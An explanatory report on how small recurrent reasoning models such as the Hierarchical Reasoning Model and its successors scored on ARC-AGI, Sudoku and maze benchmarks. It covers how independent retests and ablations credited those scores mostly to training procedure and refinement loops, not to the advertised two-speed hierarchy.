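# How often small, surprising architecture results on reasoning benchmarks become lasting advances in AI

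## What are these results, and when does one count as a lasting advance?

A neural network's architecture is the set of computations it performs and the way they connect. Every few months, a small model with a new architecture scores surprisingly well on a reasoning test, sometimes better than far larger models. In one well-known case, *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, June 2025) reported that a network of 27 million parameters scored 40.3% on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, while OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high scored 34.5%. Will such a design change how AI developers build their systems, or will it be largely forgotten in five years?

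### What the small models are made of

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts to produce the right outputs, and training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes. Its architecture is how its parts connect, which can differ between two networks even if they have the same number of parameters and learn from the same data with the same compute.

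Most leading language models use a modified form of the transformer, an architecture from 2017. Its central operation is attention, in which the network calculates, for each word (or cell of a puzzle grid), how relevant every other one is and mixes in their information in proportion. A standard transformer sends its input through a fixed stack of layers once for each token (word fragment) it produces. This limits how much it can compute in one pass, so developers have the model write out intermediate steps before its answer, called a chain of thought. These chains vary widely in length. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, describe one puzzle on which Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning and the more deliberate Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000.

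Recurrence puts the repetition inside the network instead. The same layers run again and again on an internal state, a set of numbers that never becomes text. In its simplest form each pass is

new state = f(old state + input)

where f is the same block of layers every time. The network gets more steps of computation without more parameters. In a model that Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, built to study such designs, one block of four layers runs twelve times within a single reasoning step. That is 48 layers of computation for the price, in parameters, of four.

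### A puzzle, worked through

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems for scoring and comparing models. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, break it into four parts: a problem to learn, a dataset split into training and evaluation portions, a metric and a public leaderboard. ARC-AGI, which the researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019 and the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation now runs, is the benchmark behind many of the recent surprises. Each of its tasks shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Digits stand for colours, and in this toy example from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* a 0 can be read as an empty cell:

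| | Input, top row | Input, bottom row | Output, top row | Output, bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | 1 0 | 0 0 | 1 1 | 1 1 |
| Demonstration 2 | 0 0 | 4 0 | 4 4 | 4 4 |
| Demonstration 3 | 0 0 | 6 0 | 6 6 | 6 6 |
| Test | 0 0 | 0 8 | ? | ? |

The rule is to fill the grid with the colour of the one coloured cell, so the answer is four 8s. A solver could still get this wrong, because the coloured cell is in the left-hand column in all three demonstrations, so "fill the grid with whatever colour the left column contains" fits them equally well. The left column of the test grid is empty, so a solver using that rule would output a blank grid.

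Under the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, a solver submits two answers for every test grid and passes if either matches the correct output exactly. If the correct output is four 8s, a solver that submits a blank grid and then four 8s passes, but one whose two answers each get three of the four cells right earns nothing. Some tasks have more than one test grid. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), a paper on training open models for ARC-AGI-2, gives the usual way to combine the results, which is to take the fraction of test grids solved in each task and average over tasks. A solver that gets one of a task's two grids earns half a point for that task. Shakhvalieva and colleagues' model scored 53.0% on ARC-AGI-1 with one attempt per grid and 59.5% with two, so comparing a one-attempt score with a two-attempt score can create a false lead of several points.

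Real tasks use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, describe some of the rules, such as shrinking the big object and giving it the colour of the scattered dots, or extending a green line until it meets a red one, turning whenever it hits a wall. People find most of the tasks easy. Two testers scored 97% and 98% on the original private tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), a technical report on that year's contest. For ARC-AGI-2, the harder set that followed in 2025, ARC Prize (2025) kept only tasks that at least two people had solved within two attempts.

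The organisers keep part of each collection secret. ARC-AGI-1 has 1,000 tasks, of which 800 are public, 100 semi-private and 100 private. The last two groups are hidden test sets, so developers cannot train on them or repeatedly adjust a model until it happens to do well on them. The organisers have never published the semi-private tasks, but they send them to companies' servers when testing commercial models, so some leakage is possible.

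### What "small" and "surprising" mean

A result counts as small here if its model has few parameters or little training by the standards of its time. Absolute size would be a poor way to compare cases across three decades, because a large network from the 1990s would be tiny today. The most extreme current example is Liao and Gu's system, which has 76,000 parameters, trains from scratch on one puzzle at a time and solves about 20% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks.

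A result is surprising when the score is well above what observers expected of such a model. Hindsight can distort this judgement, so the safest evidence is what similar models scored at the time and how specialists reacted when the result was published.

The phrase "beats far larger models" also deserves some suspicion, because it often compares a specialist with a generalist. Shakhvalieva and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-27B, a general language model with 27 billion parameters, on hard Sudoku puzzles without any extra training, and it solved none. Their own network, two thousand times smaller, had trained on Sudoku and solved 98.4%. That is a real achievement for a small network, but the comparison with Qwen provides almost no evidence about architecture. A more useful comparison is with a non-recurrent network that trained on the same kind of puzzle and solved 18.3%.

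### Three claims inside one headline

A headline about a small model usually bundles three claims: that the score is real, that the architecture caused it, and that the gain will carry over to large general models. Each needs its own kind of evidence. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, draw nearly the same lines with terms from the social sciences, where researchers speak of statistical, internal and external validity. (They add construct validity, which asks whether an experiment measures the thing it is supposed to measure.)

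A score's reliability depends partly on whether the test problems were kept secret and partly on luck. Freiesleben and Zezulka write that for a benchmark score to estimate performance on unseen problems of the same kind, the test problems must be independent of the model, fairly sampled, and sufficiently numerous. One hundred hidden puzzles are barely enough. By ordinary sampling arithmetic, a model that would solve 40% of all such puzzles will score between about 30% and 50% on a random hundred, 19 times out of 20. Under its testing policy for outside submissions, ARC Prize accepts a gap of up to 10 percentage points between public and semi-private scores on ARC-AGI-1, whose public tasks are easier, and up to 3 on ARC-AGI-2. It also publishes results from single runs rather than averages.

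A single run can't show seed variation, which is how much scores vary between training runs that differ only in their random starting point and the order of the data. Shakhvalieva and colleagues trained one basic recurrent design three times to predict later states of the Game of Life, a grid simulation. The scores had a standard deviation of 3.3 points, which fell to 0.1 after the team added several stabilising measures. A three-point lead from one run would be weak evidence of an improvement over the first version, but much stronger evidence of an improvement over the second.

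To show that the architecture caused the score, researchers need a comparison in which nothing else changes. König and colleagues define the effect of a change as

effect = expected score with the change − expected score without it

with the rest of the training recipe held fixed. Two tools approximate this. An ablation removes or replaces one part of a system and measures what happens to the score. A matched baseline is a standard model that gets the same data, compute and tuning as the new one. New designs seldom arrive alone; they tend to come with a new training procedure, and training procedures can matter enormously. In one experiment Shakhvalieva and colleagues kept the architecture, the data and the seed fixed and varied only how far back through the repeated passes the training signal travelled. On arithmetic puzzles with answers outside the training range, one setting scored 17.9%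 and another 71.2%. That was a single seed on a single task, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Still, a paper that had introduced a new architecture along with the better setting could easily have credited the architecture with all of it.

Comparing published models from different years doesn't solve the problem, because newer models have both newer architectures and newer training data, which developers increasingly choose with benchmark-like tasks in mind. König and colleagues call calendar time a confounder because architectures and scores change together over time, whether or not one causes the other.

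The claim that a gain carries over is the hardest to check, because an effect is defined for only one training recipe. A design may add ten points to a 10-million-parameter network trained on puzzles and nothing to a language model trained on trillions of words, and both measurements would be right. No number of small experiments can settle this, as König and colleagues point out, so someone has to train at the larger scale. Small runs have a mixed record of predicting large ones. One team accurately forecast the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs that used a thousandth of the compute, while several others found that such forecasts fail when the mix of training data changes.

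Transfer to other tasks is a separate requirement. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) followed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google across 52 benchmarks. Models that improved on one benchmark generally improved on others of the same type, but scores often fell on a new, harder benchmark of that type. Deveci and Ataman could not tell how much of the drop came from difficulty and how much from earlier exposure to the old problems.

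Any one of these claims can be true while another is false. A score can hold up on hidden puzzles even if most of it comes from the training procedure rather than the architecture. An architecture can help a small network and do nothing for a large one. A first score may also shrink on retesting while the underlying idea later helps large models, perhaps by making them faster or easier to train, which no puzzle benchmark measures. A failed replication should therefore lower confidence in a design but not rule it out, and after a successful one it is still largely uncertain whether the design will become a lasting advance.

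### Four outcomes and a base rate

The benchmark that made a design famous cannot tell us, years later, whether the design lasted. Benchmarks wear out too quickly. Of Deveci and Ataman's 52, at least one of the three companies had already passed 80% on 27, and companies tend to stop reporting a test once their models do well on it. Use in real systems is a better measure, and it allows four verdicts:

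| Outcome | Condition |
|---|---|
| Lasted | The design became standard in leading or widely used systems for at least three years, and fair comparisons credit it with a gain |
| Partly lasted | Its defining mechanism survives inside a different design, or in only some leading systems |
| Faded | Five years on, it has neither lasted nor partly lasted |
| Undecided | It is less than five years old and has not yet lasted or partly lasted |

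The time limits are conventions. Three years of standard use is long enough to rule out a passing fashion, and five years gives developers time to try an idea at scale. The drawback is that an idea adopted in the leading systems only in its eighth year will have been classed as "faded" for three years. The limits also prevent quick verdicts. A design from June 2025 cannot count as "lasted" before the middle of 2028, or as "faded" before June 2030.

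Once past designs have verdicts, a forecaster can compute a base rate, the share of past cases of a given kind that had a given outcome. The cases chosen as comparable are the reference class, and the choice can matter more than the arithmetic. In an invented example, a forecaster lists 30 small designs with surprising scores, of which 4 lasted, 5 partly lasted, 11 faded and 10 are undecided. Among the 20 with a verdict, 20% lasted. Counting the undecided designs as failures would lower that to 13%, which is unfair to young designs. But leaving them out biases the rate upward, because a design can qualify as lasted after three years and as faded only after five, so between those ages only successes have a verdict. Counting only designs that are at least five years old removes this bias.

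Relying on memory is a worse problem. If the forecaster left out another 20 designs because they had faded and been forgotten, the true rate would be 4 in 40, or 10%, half the first estimate.

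## What did the Hierarchical Reasoning Model show once others tested it?

Sapient Intelligence, an AI company in Singapore, developed the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). Wang and colleagues published it in June 2025 along with the code and trained models, so outsiders could rerun the system and test its components. At least five groups did so over the next fifteen months. Their results supported most of the reported score but little of the paper's explanation for it.

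### How the model works

HRM has two recurrent modules, each a block of four transformer layers with its own internal state. The fast module updates at every step, and the slow module updates only after the fast one has finished a round of steps:

fast state = F(fast state, slow state, puzzle)

slow state = S(slow state, fast state)

In the released version, one pass through the model has two rounds, each with two fast steps followed by one slow step. An output layer then turns the slow state into a complete answer.

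Wang and colleagues wanted to fix a known weakness of recurrent networks. The network's state tends to stop changing after a few repetitions, and further repetitions then do nothing. In HRM, each update of the slow module gives the fast module a new starting point, so the computation keeps going. The idea came from the brain, where higher areas integrate information over longer periods than lower ones. In their account, the slow module does the abstract planning and the fast module does the detailed work.

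An outer loop runs both modules for up to 16 passes. Each pass produces a draft answer, and the next pass continues from the model's two saved states. During training, the draft is compared with the correct answer after every pass and the parameters are adjusted immediately, a technique called deep supervision. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) calculates in *Less is More* that HRM's eight stored layers reach an effective depth of 384 layers.

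Training a recurrent network normally means tracing each error back through every step, so memory use grows with the number of steps. HRM traces the error back only through the last update of each module. The mathematical justification for this shortcut assumes that the modules' states have reached a fixed point, where another update would leave them unchanged.

The model also learns when to stop. After each pass, a small extra output estimates whether stopping or continuing is more likely to lead to a correct answer. Stopping early saves time in training, where HRM averaged fewer than two passes per Sudoku. At test time, the released code ignores this estimate and runs all 16 passes.

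For ARC-AGI, HRM also needs a puzzle identifier, a learned token that stands for the task. In the toy task of filling a grid with the colour of its one coloured cell, a language model would receive the three demonstrations and the test grid together. HRM receives only a single grid and the identifier, so it has to learn during training that this identifier means "fill the grid".

Before training, the software makes about 1,000 altered copies of each task by rotating, flipping and shifting the grids and swapping colours, and gives each copy its own identifier. At test time, HRM solves the altered versions of the test grid. The software then reverses the alterations and uses the two most common answers as the model's two attempts.

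### What Sapient claimed, and how people reacted

Besides ARC-AGI, Wang and colleagues used two collections of puzzles that have exact solutions. Sudoku-Extreme contains Sudokus on which a good solver program has to guess and backtrack 22 times on average. Maze-Hard asks for the shortest route through a 30-by-30 maze. These were the claimed scores, in per cent:

| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard |
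|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 40.3 | 5.0 | 55.0 | 74.5 |
| One-pass transformer, same training data | 27 million | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenAI's o3-mini-high | not public | 34.5 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 scored 21.2% on ARC-AGI-1 and also failed every Sudoku and maze.

The large models in this comparison were not the strongest available. OpenAI's full o3 had reached 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private tasks in December 2024, a result that *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* lists beside HRM's. The count of "1000 training samples" also left out altered copies of the puzzles. With those included, the Sudoku training set held about a million puzzles, according to Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*. The "nearly perfect performance" on Sudoku, which the abstract mentions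 right after the 1,000 samples, came from an experiment with 3.8 million training puzzles. When trained on 1,000, HRM solved just over half.

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) drew a very large public response for a 27-million-parameter puzzle solver. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that discussions of it on X had more than 4 million views by mid-August. *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Ge, Liao and Poggio, 2025) reports that the code collected 10,000 stars on GitHub in two months. A press release from Sapient Intelligence (2025) promoted a "brain-inspired architecture", and Harvey (2025) compared the model's speed with ChatGPT's in a 30 July article, *This New AI is 100x Faster at Reasoning Than ChatGPT*.

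Some practitioners were unsurprised by HRM. A Bluesky thread that Kellogg (2025) saved on 4 August included the view that small specialised models had always done well on narrow tasks and that developers were neglecting them. Another suggestion in the thread was that "hierarchical recurrent transformers" would be a better name. Kellogg concluded that ARC-AGI is hard only for language models. On that reading, HRM's score reflects the difference between specialised and general models, which leaves little to explain by analogy with the brain.

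### The score on hidden puzzles

ARC Prize published its tests of HRM on 15 August 2025. HRM scored 32% on 100 semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, about 9 points below the 41% that ARC Prize gives as the claimed public score. The paper reports 40.3%.

The 9-point drop from the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks to the hidden ones is not alarming. ARC Prize had not calibrated the two sets to be equally difficult, and it called the gap "on the high side of normal variation". A model that had merely fitted itself to the public tasks might have fallen to 10% or less. Even if the two sets were equally hard, chance alone could plausibly produce the gap, because 9 points is only about 1.7 standard errors with 400 public tasks and 100 hidden ones.

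On ARC-AGI-2, the model scored 2% on 120 hidden tasks, or two or three puzzles, compared with a claimed 5% on the public tasks. ARC Prize did not consider this meaningful progress. The public and hidden tasks in this benchmark are designed to be equally difficult, so a harder test set can't explain the lower score, but chance could, because the model solved so few puzzles.

HRM's ARC-AGI-1 run took 9 hours and 16 minutes and cost $148.50. Most language models answer such puzzles without any new training, but HRM must first train on a set of them. A claim that it reasons 100 times faster can therefore be true only if training time isn't counted.

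The first of the headline's three claims, that the score is real, largely held up. A network of this size solves about a third of ARC-AGI-1's hidden tasks.

### What produced the score

To test whether the two-speed architecture caused HRM's performance, ARC Prize replaced both modules with an ordinary transformer of 27 million parameters and kept the rest of the system, including the outer loop. The transformer came within about 5 points of HRM, although nobody had tuned its settings. The two scored the same with a single pass through the loop. HRM led when both made several passes, but its lead narrowed as the number of passes grew. HRM also used more computation than the transformer, which may account for some of its lead.

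The outer loop made a much bigger difference. Adding a second pass to refine the first draft raised the score by 13 points, and using eight passes instead of one doubled it.

Jolicoeur-Martineau gives more exact figures from the same tests, and they allow a rough division of the credit:

| System | Score on public ARC-AGI-1 tasks |
|---|---|
| HRM without refinement | 19% |
| Ordinary transformer with refinement | 35.7% |
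| HRM with refinement | 39.0% |

Refinement without the hierarchy accounts for about 17 of the 20 points between the first row and the last, and the two modules add about 3. Those 3 points are no more than the seed variation that Shakhvalieva and colleagues measured in a basic recurrent network, so the modules' contribution is uncertain.

The original paper's baseline shows how HRM's improvement came to be misattributed. Wang and colleagues compared HRM with a single-pass transformer that scored 21.0%, and attributed the "more than twofold" improvement to the hierarchy together with adaptive halting, which comes with the outer loop. HRM differed from that baseline in both the hierarchy and the outer loop, and the paper had no ablation table to separate their effects, an omission that Jolicoeur-Martineau also criticised.

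Refinement helped mainly during training. A model that ARC Prize trained with up to 16 passes but tested with only one still scored over 15 points more than a model trained with one pass. Extra passes at test time added comparatively little, and Wang and colleagues had already reported minimal gains from them on ARC-AGI. Learned halting changed the score by only a few points compared with a fixed 16 passes.

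It is hard to say whether HRM's architecture deserves the credit for its results, because its loop combines an architectural choice, recurrence, with a training procedure, correcting the draft after every pass. The Universal Transformer had combined recurrence with learned halting years earlier. ARC Prize's experiments suggest that the training procedure matters more on ARC-AGI. Either way, HRM's headline feature, a slow planning module that guides a faster one, contributed little.

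The altered copies of each task also mattered, but Sapient didn't need the 1,000 per task it used. Three hundred did almost as well, and 30 came within 4% of the best result. The copies again helped mainly during training. A model trained on many copies lost little accuracy when fewer were used for voting.

### Learning from the test's own examples

HRM's training data for ARC-AGI-1 came from 960 tasks: 400 from the public training set, 160 from a related collection called ConceptARC, and the 400 evaluation tasks later used to score it. Training on the evaluation tasks wasn't cheating, because HRM used only their solved demonstrations, which any solver may study, and not the answers to their test grids. In the toy task, it would have learned from the grids full of 1s, 4s and 6s, but not from the grid full of 8s.

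Training on demonstrations from the evaluation tasks limits what the score can show. When ARC Prize removed the other 560 tasks and trained only on the demonstrations from the 400 evaluation tasks, the model still scored 31%, about three quarters of its original score. ARC Prize concluded that HRM was doing test-time training, in which a model adjusts its parameters to the problems it is about to solve. In effect, training stores a small program for each task in the network.

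Liao and Gu's system, CompressARC, goes further by training on one puzzle at a time. The network learns to turn random numbers into the puzzle's known grids, while a penalty limits how much information it can store. The shortest description of a puzzle probably captures its rule, and a network that has captured the rule should also fill in the missing grid correctly. Chollet and colleagues report that the system takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card, and that the work won third place among the 2025 contest's papers.

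A table in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* compares scores by training data. On the public evaluation tasks, CompressARC solved 20% when trained on one puzzle at a time, HRM solved 31% when trained on the evaluation tasks together, and HRM solved 40.3% when trained on all its data. More data seems to help, but CompressARC and HRM are also different networks. ARC Prize guessed that HRM would score about 21% if it, too, trained on one task at a time, but did not have time to run the experiment.

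CompressARC is also a reminder that design can matter a great deal in this setting. A standard image network, the U-Net, solved 0.75% of the tasks when Liao and Gu trained it on one puzzle at a time. Their own network treats all colours and orientations alike by construction, whereas HRM has to learn this from its altered copies. (The comparison is not a clean test of architecture, since CompressARC's compression objective differs too.)

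HRM's puzzle identifiers impose a harder limit. A trained HRM has no identifier for a new ARC task, so it cannot attempt the task until it is retrained with the new demonstrations included. The Sapient team told ARC Prize that earlier versions read the demonstrations directly and worked well on larger sets of ARC-like puzzles, but that identifiers did much better on ARC's scarce data. The 32% therefore measures how well a small network can learn a hundred specific rules from a few examples of each. It is weak evidence of a general ability to solve new tasks.

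### What happens inside

Later studies examined HRM's behaviour one pass at a time, mostly on Sudoku. The oddest finding comes from *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026), which gave a model that could solve extremely hard puzzles some completed Sudokus with a single row or cell blanked out. The model reached a correct solution and kept it only about 75% of the time. Often it found the answer in the first pass or two and then overwrote it. Sometimes it never found the answer, even with one empty cell.

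These failures matter because the training shortcut relies on the model staying at a solution once it reaches one. Jolicoeur-Martineau had already doubted this on theoretical grounds, since HRM makes only four updates before treating its states as settled, and the original paper's plot shows them still changing. Ren and Liu traced the problem to the training data, which contained only very hard puzzles. When they added easier copies with some blanks filled in, the failures on simple puzzles disappeared and accuracy on the hard ones rose from 55.0% to 59.9%.

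Ren and Liu describe the model's behavior on hard puzzles as "guessing". The error usually fell quickly at first, stayed flat for many passes, and then either dropped abruptly to zero or never reached it. In some failures, the model's state had settled on a wrong grid that broke only a few of Sudoku's rules, and small changes to that grid made it worse before they made it better.

If the model is guessing, more guesses should help. Ren and Liu relabelled the digits of each puzzle in nine ways, ran ten saved versions of the model from the same training run, and took a majority vote. Together with the easier training puzzles, this raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 55.0% to 96.9%. On Maze-Hard, relabelling and voting alone raised it from 74.5% to 93.3%. Voting required many more runs per puzzle, but the architecture stayed the same. The 42-point Sudoku gain from data and voting is several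 times larger than any gain ARC Prize could attribute to the hierarchy, although the two figures come from different puzzles.

Rodrigues and Kang describe the same model as performing "constraint-aware iterative refinement", which sounds like the opposite of guessing. Much of the difference between the two accounts comes from averaging. Averaged over hundreds of puzzles, the error falls smoothly from pass to pass, as Ren and Liu also found. The sudden jumps appear only in individual puzzles. Rodrigues and Kang also saw the model's internal state settle on puzzles it solved and keep changing on those it failed, which fits a search that sometimes fails to reach the solution.

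Their most informative experiments tested the division of labour between the slow planning module and the fast worker module. Partway through a Sudoku, they replaced the slow module's state with the corresponding state from a different puzzle. Accuracy per cell fell by about 60 percentage points, and the output shifted towards the other puzzle's solution. Replacing the fast state lowered accuracy by only about 2 points. So in Sudoku the slow state holds the developing solution. In mazes, swapping the fast state lowered the share of valid routes by 43 to 56 points, while swapping the slow state did little until the final pass. Each state's role therefore depended on the particular training run, whereas a module built for abstract planning should presumably plan in both tasks.

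The original evidence for HRM's brain analogy was that, after training, the activity of its slow module spread over about three times as many dimensions as that of its fast module. An untrained network showed no such difference between the modules. The corresponding ratio in mouse cortex is about 2.25. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that this evidence was only correlational and did not show that the model needed the hierarchy.

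Rodrigues and Kang's results also complicate Sapient chief executive Guan Wang's claim to VentureBeat that people can decode and visualise the model's internal processes. A simple classifier could tell from the model's internal state whether a Sudoku cell broke a rule, with about 88% accuracy. But when Rodrigues and Kang deleted the information that the classifier relied on, the model's answers changed no more than when they deleted a random direction of the same size, so the model may not be using that information.

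### Why the studies disagree about the hierarchy

No retest found that the hierarchy was the main source of HRM's performance. The studies do differ on whether it helps a little, does nothing or slightly hurts:

| Study | Task | What replaced the hierarchy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize | ARC-AGI-1 | One transformer of equal size, same outer loop | HRM up to about 5 points better, with more compute |
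| Ge and colleagues | Sudoku | One eight-layer module, same outer loop | Equal or slightly better than HRM; training took 1h 48m instead of 4h 21m |
| Rodrigues and Kang | Sudoku | One recurrent transformer with a single state | Slightly better than HRM, at its best checkpoint |
| Jolicoeur-Martineau | Sudoku | One carried state instead of two, in a simpler successor | 71.9%, against 87.4% with two |

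Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a plain transformer. Ge and colleagues call their replacement a "plain transformer", but it still runs in the outer loop. The plain transformer in Rodrigues and Kang's study makes a single pass, and it solved at most 0.4% of 500 Sudokus. Both studies are consistent with recurrence being essential on Sudoku and the second module being unnecessary.

"Hierarchy" can also mean several things: two separate networks, two update speeds or two stored states. In her successor design, the Tiny Recursive Model, Jolicoeur-Martineau found that one network did better than two (87.4% against 82.4%), but that two states did better than one. Her explanation, which doesn't involve planning, is that one state holds the current answer and the other holds the working that led to it, so a model that has to squeeze both into one state loses something. If she is right,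 part of Wang and colleagues' design is useful for a different reason from the one they gave.

The remaining differences are small enough that they could come from how the studies were run. ARC Prize matched the number of parameters but not the amount of computation, which favours HRM. Rodrigues and Kang's choice of checkpoint favours their recurrent transformer, which solved 51.4% of the test puzzles at its best checkpoint but between 25% and 34% at the three others they list. They picked the best one using the same 500 puzzles. They also compared it with Sapient's released HRM without retraining HRM under their own conditions. Ren and Liu, who are sometimes counted among the sceptics, did not test the hierarchy. They left it out of their analysis because earlier ablations had found it unimportant.

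Ge and colleagues also questioned whether the training method was new. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps, learn to map a partly noisy picture to a finished one. HRM similarly learns to map a partly finished answer to a complete one, and both use almost the same shortcut to skip the earlier steps. The method looked new for recurrent networks but was already fairly routine in image generation.

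The original story was still circulating three months after ARC Prize's tests. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Sapient's founders had turned down a multimillion-dollar offer from Elon Musk's xAI because they wanted "a new architecture" that would overcome the limits of large language models.

These tests could not show whether HRM's gains carry over to large language models, because every version tested had about 28 million parameters or fewer and worked on grid puzzles. One result gives reason for caution. When Jolicoeur-Martineau doubled the number of layers in her successor model and cut the repetitions to keep the computation similar, accuracy on Sudoku fell from 87.4% to 79.5%. She suspected overfitting, because a larger network can memorise 1,000 training puzzles more easily than a small one that has to reuse the same layers. If she is right, some of the advantage of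 small recurrent designs comes from the scarcity of their training data, and it could shrink in a language model trained on trillions of words.

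## Where has the work that followed that model got to?

HRM's successors have improved on its scores while discarding most of its design. By late 2026, the best of them solved more than half of ARC-AGI-1's public tasks, and Sapient had applied the two-speed architecture to language. On ARC-AGI-2, however, HRM's successors were still below 20%, while the winner of the 2026 contest passed 90%.

### The Tiny Recursive Model

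The first successor came in October 2025, when Jolicoeur-Martineau published the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). It keeps HRM's outer loop of draft answers but replaces the two modules with a single two-layer network of 7 million parameters. The network maintains two states, its current answer and the working behind that answer. One round of updates looks like this:

working = f(working + answer + puzzle), six times

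answer = f(answer + working), once

The same network can do both jobs because only the first update includes the puzzle, so the network can distinguish the jobs by whether the puzzle is in its input. TRM makes up to 16 passes of three rounds each, with a correction after every pass during training. On a Sudoku, the output layer can turn the answer state into a filled-in grid at any point, but the working state doesn't correspond to a grid.

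TRM scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2 with two attempts at each public task, compared with HRM's 40.3% and 5.0%. It beat DeepSeek R1, o3-mini-high and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was far behind xAI's Grok-4, which scored 66.7% and 16.0% according to the TRM paper.

TRM's best scores come from two different networks. For Sudoku, Jolicoeur-Martineau replaced attention with a simpler layer that mixes all 81 cells in a fixed way, which raised accuracy from 74.7% to 87.4%. This version solved no mazes and only 29.6% of ARC-AGI-1, so the best ARC scores come from the version with attention.

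Most of the improvement on Sudoku depended on a change in training. HRM traces each error back through only the last update of each module, while TRM traces it through all seven updates of the last round. When Jolicoeur-Martineau restored a one-step shortcut like HRM's, accuracy fell from 87.4% to 56.5%, barely above HRM's 55.0%.

*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) examined a trained TRM that ARC Prize had released. The model scored 40% with one final answer per task, chosen by a vote over 1,000 altered copies of the puzzle, and 29.25% without the vote. The first recursion step gave 38.25%, and further steps added about two points, so this model did little refining at test time. It solved nothing when given blank or random puzzle identifiers. Like HRM, TRM must therefore be retrained for every new task.

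### What later teams removed

Three later papers took the simplification further. In December 2025, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Reasoning Model*, returned to a plain looped transformer (one block of layers that runs repeatedly) and added two small changes. Shakhvalieva and colleagues retrained the whole family in one experimental setup in September 2026 and built their own model from the best parts. In November, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, reduced TRM to one state and one loop. These are the scores on the public tasks, in per cent:

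| Model | ARC-AGI-1, one attempt | ARC-AGI-1, two attempts | ARC-AGI-2, one attempt | ARC-AGI-2, two attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 34.4 | 40.3 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| TRM | 40.0 | 44.6 | 4.6 | 7.8 |
| Universal Reasoning Model (URM) | 53.8 | – | 16.0 | – |
| Shakhvalieva and colleagues' model | 53.0 | 59.5 | 10.8 | 11.7 |
| Simpler Tiny Recursive Model (STRM) | – | 50.0 | – | 8.3 |

The one-attempt scores for HRM and TRM come from reruns by Gao and colleagues, and the others come from each model's own paper. The September 2026 model scored 59.5% with two attempts, but with one attempt it did slightly worse than URM had nine months earlier.

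URM shows that ARC-AGI-1 requires little of the elaborate recursion. Before any additions, Gao and colleagues' looped transformer scored 40.0% with four layers and 36.25% with two. TRM, which has two layers, also scored 40.0% in their rerun. Leaving the first two of the looped transformer's eight loops out of the error tracing raised its score to 45.3%. Adding a short convolution, which mixes information between neighbouring positions, raised it to 53.8%. The model also depended heavily on the gated activation in its feed-forward layers, an ordinary component of modern transformers. Replacing it with a simpler function lowered the score by 15 points.

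It is unclear whether the loop itself is necessary. Gao and colleagues' plain looped transformer scored 40.0%, against 23.75% for a 32-layer transformer that used the same amount of computation. But their non-recurrent baselines may have been poorly trained. One of the larger ones scored 0% with one attempt, and an ordinary eight-layer transformer of the same width as URM scored at most 8.5%. In Shakhvalieva and colleagues' setup, an eight-layer transformer without recurrence scored 30.75%, close to the 32.0% they report for HRM. With two attempts it reached 33.5%, against 40.3% for HRM. The two eight-layer baselines are much the same, but their scores differ by more than 20 points, which is more than the advantage Gao and colleagues measured for recurrence.

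Shakhvalieva and colleagues' recurrent model still beat this control by 22 points with one attempt, but it used up to 48 times as much computation per answer. We don't know how much of that lead would remain at equal computation. The case for recurrence is much stronger on puzzles that need long chains of deduction or search. The recurrent model solved 84.7% of the mazes, compared with 8% for the control.

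The ARC-AGI-2 scores are less dependable, since each of the 120 public tasks is worth 0.83 points. In Shakhvalieva and colleagues' tests, TRM solved 2.5% with two attempts, compared with the published 7.8%. URM solved 7.5%, but they ran a two-layer version, and the published 16.0% came from a four-layer one. Some of their other baselines may not be new runs. They list 40.3% for HRM and 44.6% for TRM on ARC-AGI-1. These match the published scores exactly, but neither is possible under their scoring, which counts whole tasks out of 400.

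### Why one state can be enough

Jolicoeur-Martineau had found that TRM did much worse with one state than with two. Glass and colleagues got a single state to work by making it change gradually:

new state = (1 − a) × old state + a × f(old state + puzzle)

The rate a varies across the state's 512 channels. A channel with a = 1 holds only the network's latest output, while one with a = 1/49, the slowest rate, averages outputs over dozens of steps. The output layer reads only the slower half of the channels, so anything the network computes quickly has to persist before it can affect the answer.

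With the same data, number of parameters and computation, STRM solved 92.1% of the Sudokus at its best checkpoint, and TRM solved 88.3% at its best. The gap was wider at the end of training (91.2% against 77.3%) because TRM's accuracy on new puzzles had started to fall. The two models did equally well on mazes. Glass and colleagues did not retrain TRM on ARC-AGI, so STRM's lead there is based on a comparison with TRM's published scores.

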